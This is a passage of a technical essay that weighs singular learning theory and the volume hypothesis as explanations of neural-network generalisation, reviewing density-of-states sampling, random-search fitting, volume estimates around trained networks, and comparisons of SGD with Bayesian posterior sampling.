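An earlier essay by Vaintrob, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, grants that the theory is exact for a fixed network with enough data. Its objections don't rely on the value 64. One is that exact singularities are fragile. For example, a single weight with loss $w^4$ has $\lambda=1/4$. Adding $0.001\,w^2$ to the loss changes the limiting value to 1/2, but the change only becomes visible at around a million examples. With fewer examples, the $w^4$ singularity is still the better description, even though it is no longer exact.

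This example also supports the theory, since it shows that an approximate singularity can be a good guide over a wide range of dataset sizes. Whether real networks have such a range is an empirical question, and Vaintrob gives two cases where they seem not to. The first is the mean-field theory of modular addition, where the main part of the free energy is a fixed amount per neuron. This amount comes from an integral over the distribution of one neuron's weights, not from the neighbourhood of any singular point. The second is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller ones. The theory works there if some singular values of the matrix are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger, but in trained networks they seem to fall off like a power law, with no gap.

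Defenders of singular learning theory have conceded that nobody knows what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. Their case is that the theory still narrows the problem. At large $P$, the expected loss of a posterior sample on new data is about

$$L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{P},$$

where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, is half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, summed over examples. Explaining generalisation then comes down to explaining why training arrives at networks with a low loss and a small $\lambda+\nu$.

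Vaintrob does not object to the measurements either. $\hat\lambda$ describes how fast low-loss volume shrinks at a given amount of data, whether or not a singularity is responsible, and Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that it tracked the difference between memorising and generalising networks on modular addition. Vaintrob disagrees with the stronger claim, made in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, that degeneracy in the loss landscape explains why networks generalise. A finite-data estimate of $\lambda$ can support that claim only if the degeneracy it detects is geometric.

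### Counting networks at every level of accuracy

Flat-histogram sampling estimates the density of states over a range of losses instead of extrapolating from one solution. Plain random sampling can't do this. Mele and colleagues calculate that trying one setting per nanosecond would take more than $10^{13}$ years to cover every setting of just 100 binary weights.

The Wang–Landau algorithm avoids this problem with a biased random walk. It proposes flipping a few weights at a time and accepts a move from level $E$ to level $E'$ with probability $\min(1,g(E)/g(E'))$, where $g$ is the current estimate of the number of settings at each level. After every step, it raises $g$ at the walk's current level. This makes frequently visited levels harder to enter and pushes the walk towards rare ones. Once the visits are spread evenly across levels, the algorithm repeats the process with smaller increments.

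*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* applies the method to training and test accuracy together. The networks were small image classifiers with about 76,000 or 152,000 binary weights, and the longest run took 645 hours. Among weights that classify every training image correctly, the density peaks at the test accuracy of a typical fitting network. The table compares this accuracy with that from gradient-based training for the smallest network on MNIST.

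| Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, for three architectures and two datasets. The paper presents this as a way to reconcile the two explanations, with the optimiser mattering most when data are scarce and volume becoming the main factor as data accumulate.

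The evidence for that trend depends on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With 600 images, gradient-based training was still 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate in every case, so volume alone does not explain its accuracy at these dataset sizes.

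Binary weights also have no prior variance to set. Every weight has the same magnitude, so the penalty on weight size is the same for all networks, and the experiment can't show how a stronger prior would shift the peak.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the density for continuous weights. On several tasks, the networks that were most numerous at a low training loss predicted as well as or better than networks trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it faded at a width of 1,000. Each weight had a uniform prior on an interval whose length shrinks as the inverse square root of the width. With this prior, log prior mass equals log volume up to a constant, and large weights inside the interval carry no penalty. Yang and colleagues report that changing the interval made no qualitative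 difference.

An earlier study by Zhang, on points arranged in spirals, found that the most common kind of network with zero training error had very high test accuracy, and that this accuracy increased with network depth.

### Guessing until a network fits

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to draw random weights until a network fits all the training data. The accepted networks are exact samples from the prior restricted to perfect fits, so there is no need to check whether a sampler has converged. But if the fitting networks have prior mass $p$, the search takes $1/p$ draws on average, which is more than $10^{17}$ draws when $p = e^{-40}$.

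Chiang and colleagues used this approach in 2022 and found that random search generalised about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that random search generalised worse than SGD, and they attributed the earlier result to its initialisation and loss normalisation. Using wider networks helped SGD but not random search. Their tests had two classes and at most 32 training examples, which is where *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also finds the largest advantage for optimisation.

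Random search should eventually generalise. If the target function has prior mass $p$, the search should find a perfect fit within about $1/p$ draws. It has then in effect chosen from about $1/p$ candidates, and the number of examples needed to rule out the bad ones grows only like $\log(1/p)$. A target that random networks often compute is therefore easy to learn this way. By this argument, generalisation depends on the prior over functions, so changing the prior variance matters if it changes which functions are common. It doesn't change them in a bias-free ReLU network that only has to get the class right, because rescaling a layer never changes the sign of the output or which output is largest.

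### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the prior mass around a single trained network. They define its neighbourhood as the weights reachable from it in a straight line before the predictions change by more than a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They pick random directions, measure how far the weights can move in each before crossing this limit, and combine the distances into an estimate of the neighbourhood's probability under the Gaussian distribution used for initialisation.

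For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability of drawing such a network at random is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 27 nats per weight. For a weight near zero to contribute 27 nats, it would have to be fixed to within a few trillionths of its prior standard deviation. So either the trained weights lie many prior standard deviations from zero, or the true probability is much larger than the estimate.

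The method is known to underestimate volume. In a thousand dimensions, the volume depends on the thousandth power of the distance to the boundary, so a few very long directions can contain nearly all of it. For example, an ellipsoid with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10 has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.16, but a random direction from its centre typically reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.41. The typical estimate is then too small by a factor of about $10^{352}$. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects. This raised their estimates considerably, but they don't know how close the results are to the true volumes.

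Comparisons between networks may still be informative. In one experiment, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights was trained normally on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version was trained with an extra loss that encouraged mistakes on held-out images. At the end of training, the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume. But its volume had been larger for much of training, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. Volume also fell steadily during training, so a large volume can just mean that a network hasn't learned much yet.

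Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume shrank like $\varepsilon^{D/2}$ as they tightened the limit $\varepsilon$, as it would for a network with no redundancy. They suggest that the KL criterion or the Gaussian prior is responsible. The method itself would also tend to produce this scaling, because the divergence grows quadratically along nearly every random direction, even if many special directions are flat. The distance at which the divergence reaches the limit therefore scales like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and its $D$th power like $\varepsilon^{D/2}$.

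These estimates depend directly on the prior variance. Doubling the prior standard deviation lowers the prior's peak log density by $\log 2$ nats for every tightly constrained weight, or up to 21 million nats for a network the size of Pythia 31M, and cuts the weight penalty to a quarter. In directions that don't affect the predictions, such as weights attached to pixels that are always blank, the neighbourhood extends to infinity, and only the Gaussian prior keeps its volume finite. The absolute numbers therefore mean little without the prior. When two networks of the same architecture are compared, most of the effect of changing the prior cancels, but the network with larger weights gains more from a weaker prior.

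### Does gradient descent sample by volume?

A solution with a large volume is probable under the posterior, but gradient descent doesn't necessarily find it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly compared the solutions found by training with those drawn from the posterior. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated the training a million times from different random weights. After each run, they recorded the network's labels for 100 test images, and treated each distinct labelling as a function. They then drew a million labellings from the posterior of the corresponding infinitely wide network.

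Only 913 of the about $10^{30}$ possible labellings of 100 images appeared in both samples, but these made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Their frequencies under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, convolutional networks, and a recurrent network trained on film reviews.

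This is good evidence that SGD and the posterior make similar predictions on these tasks, but the 913 matching functions are not independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for individual images gave accurate probabilities for combinations of errors. The functions' probabilities therefore agree because the two methods have similar error rates on each image. Two fairly accurate classifiers might well have similar error rates even if volume had no influence on one of them. The comparison also uses a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, so it leaves out any effect of feature learning on the posterior.

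Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the exact form of the prior hardly changes the probabilities of functions in ReLU networks. The prior's scale should matter more in the squared-error comparison. With negligible label noise, a larger kernel only widens the spread of the outputs, so sampled networks would disagree more often about the harder images.

Gradient descent does not sample the posterior at the level of individual weights. Scherlis and Belrose show this for a quadratic loss with weights initialised from a Gaussian distribution. Noiseless gradient descent shrinks the spread in a direction of curvature $h$ by a factor of $e^{-ht}$ after time $t$. For curvatures of 1 and 2, the two spreads differ by a factor of about 148 at $t=5$, whereas under a posterior with plenty of data they differ by a factor of 1.4. Scherlis and Belrose therefore defend a weaker hypothesis,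 that training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its prior mass, however the weights are distributed inside it. Under this hypothesis, the relevant prior variance is that of the initial weights. Their volume estimates are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it, because they don't measure how often training reaches each region.

Noise from the training batches could bring SGD closer to the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like Langevin sampling if this noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point. In real networks the noise varies with direction and position, which can make SGD favour large regions even more strongly than Langevin sampling does. In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*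 (2018), SGD found minima with higher entropy than Langevin dynamics or gradient descent without noise did, on a simple image task and a linear network. Among solutions with the same training error, those with higher entropy had lower test error.

Optimisers can also miss the largest region. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares grokking to a liquid that cools too quickly and freezes into a disordered glass. In this analogy, gradient-based training reaches a low loss so fast that the network gets stuck among solutions that don't generalise, even though higher-entropy solutions do.

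Networks with the same test accuracy can respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) takes networks that have learned modular arithmetic and trains them to memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled for high entropy kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. The high-entropy networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank before and after training on the noisy data, so they might have kept more of their accuracy because of this higher rank rather than volume itself.
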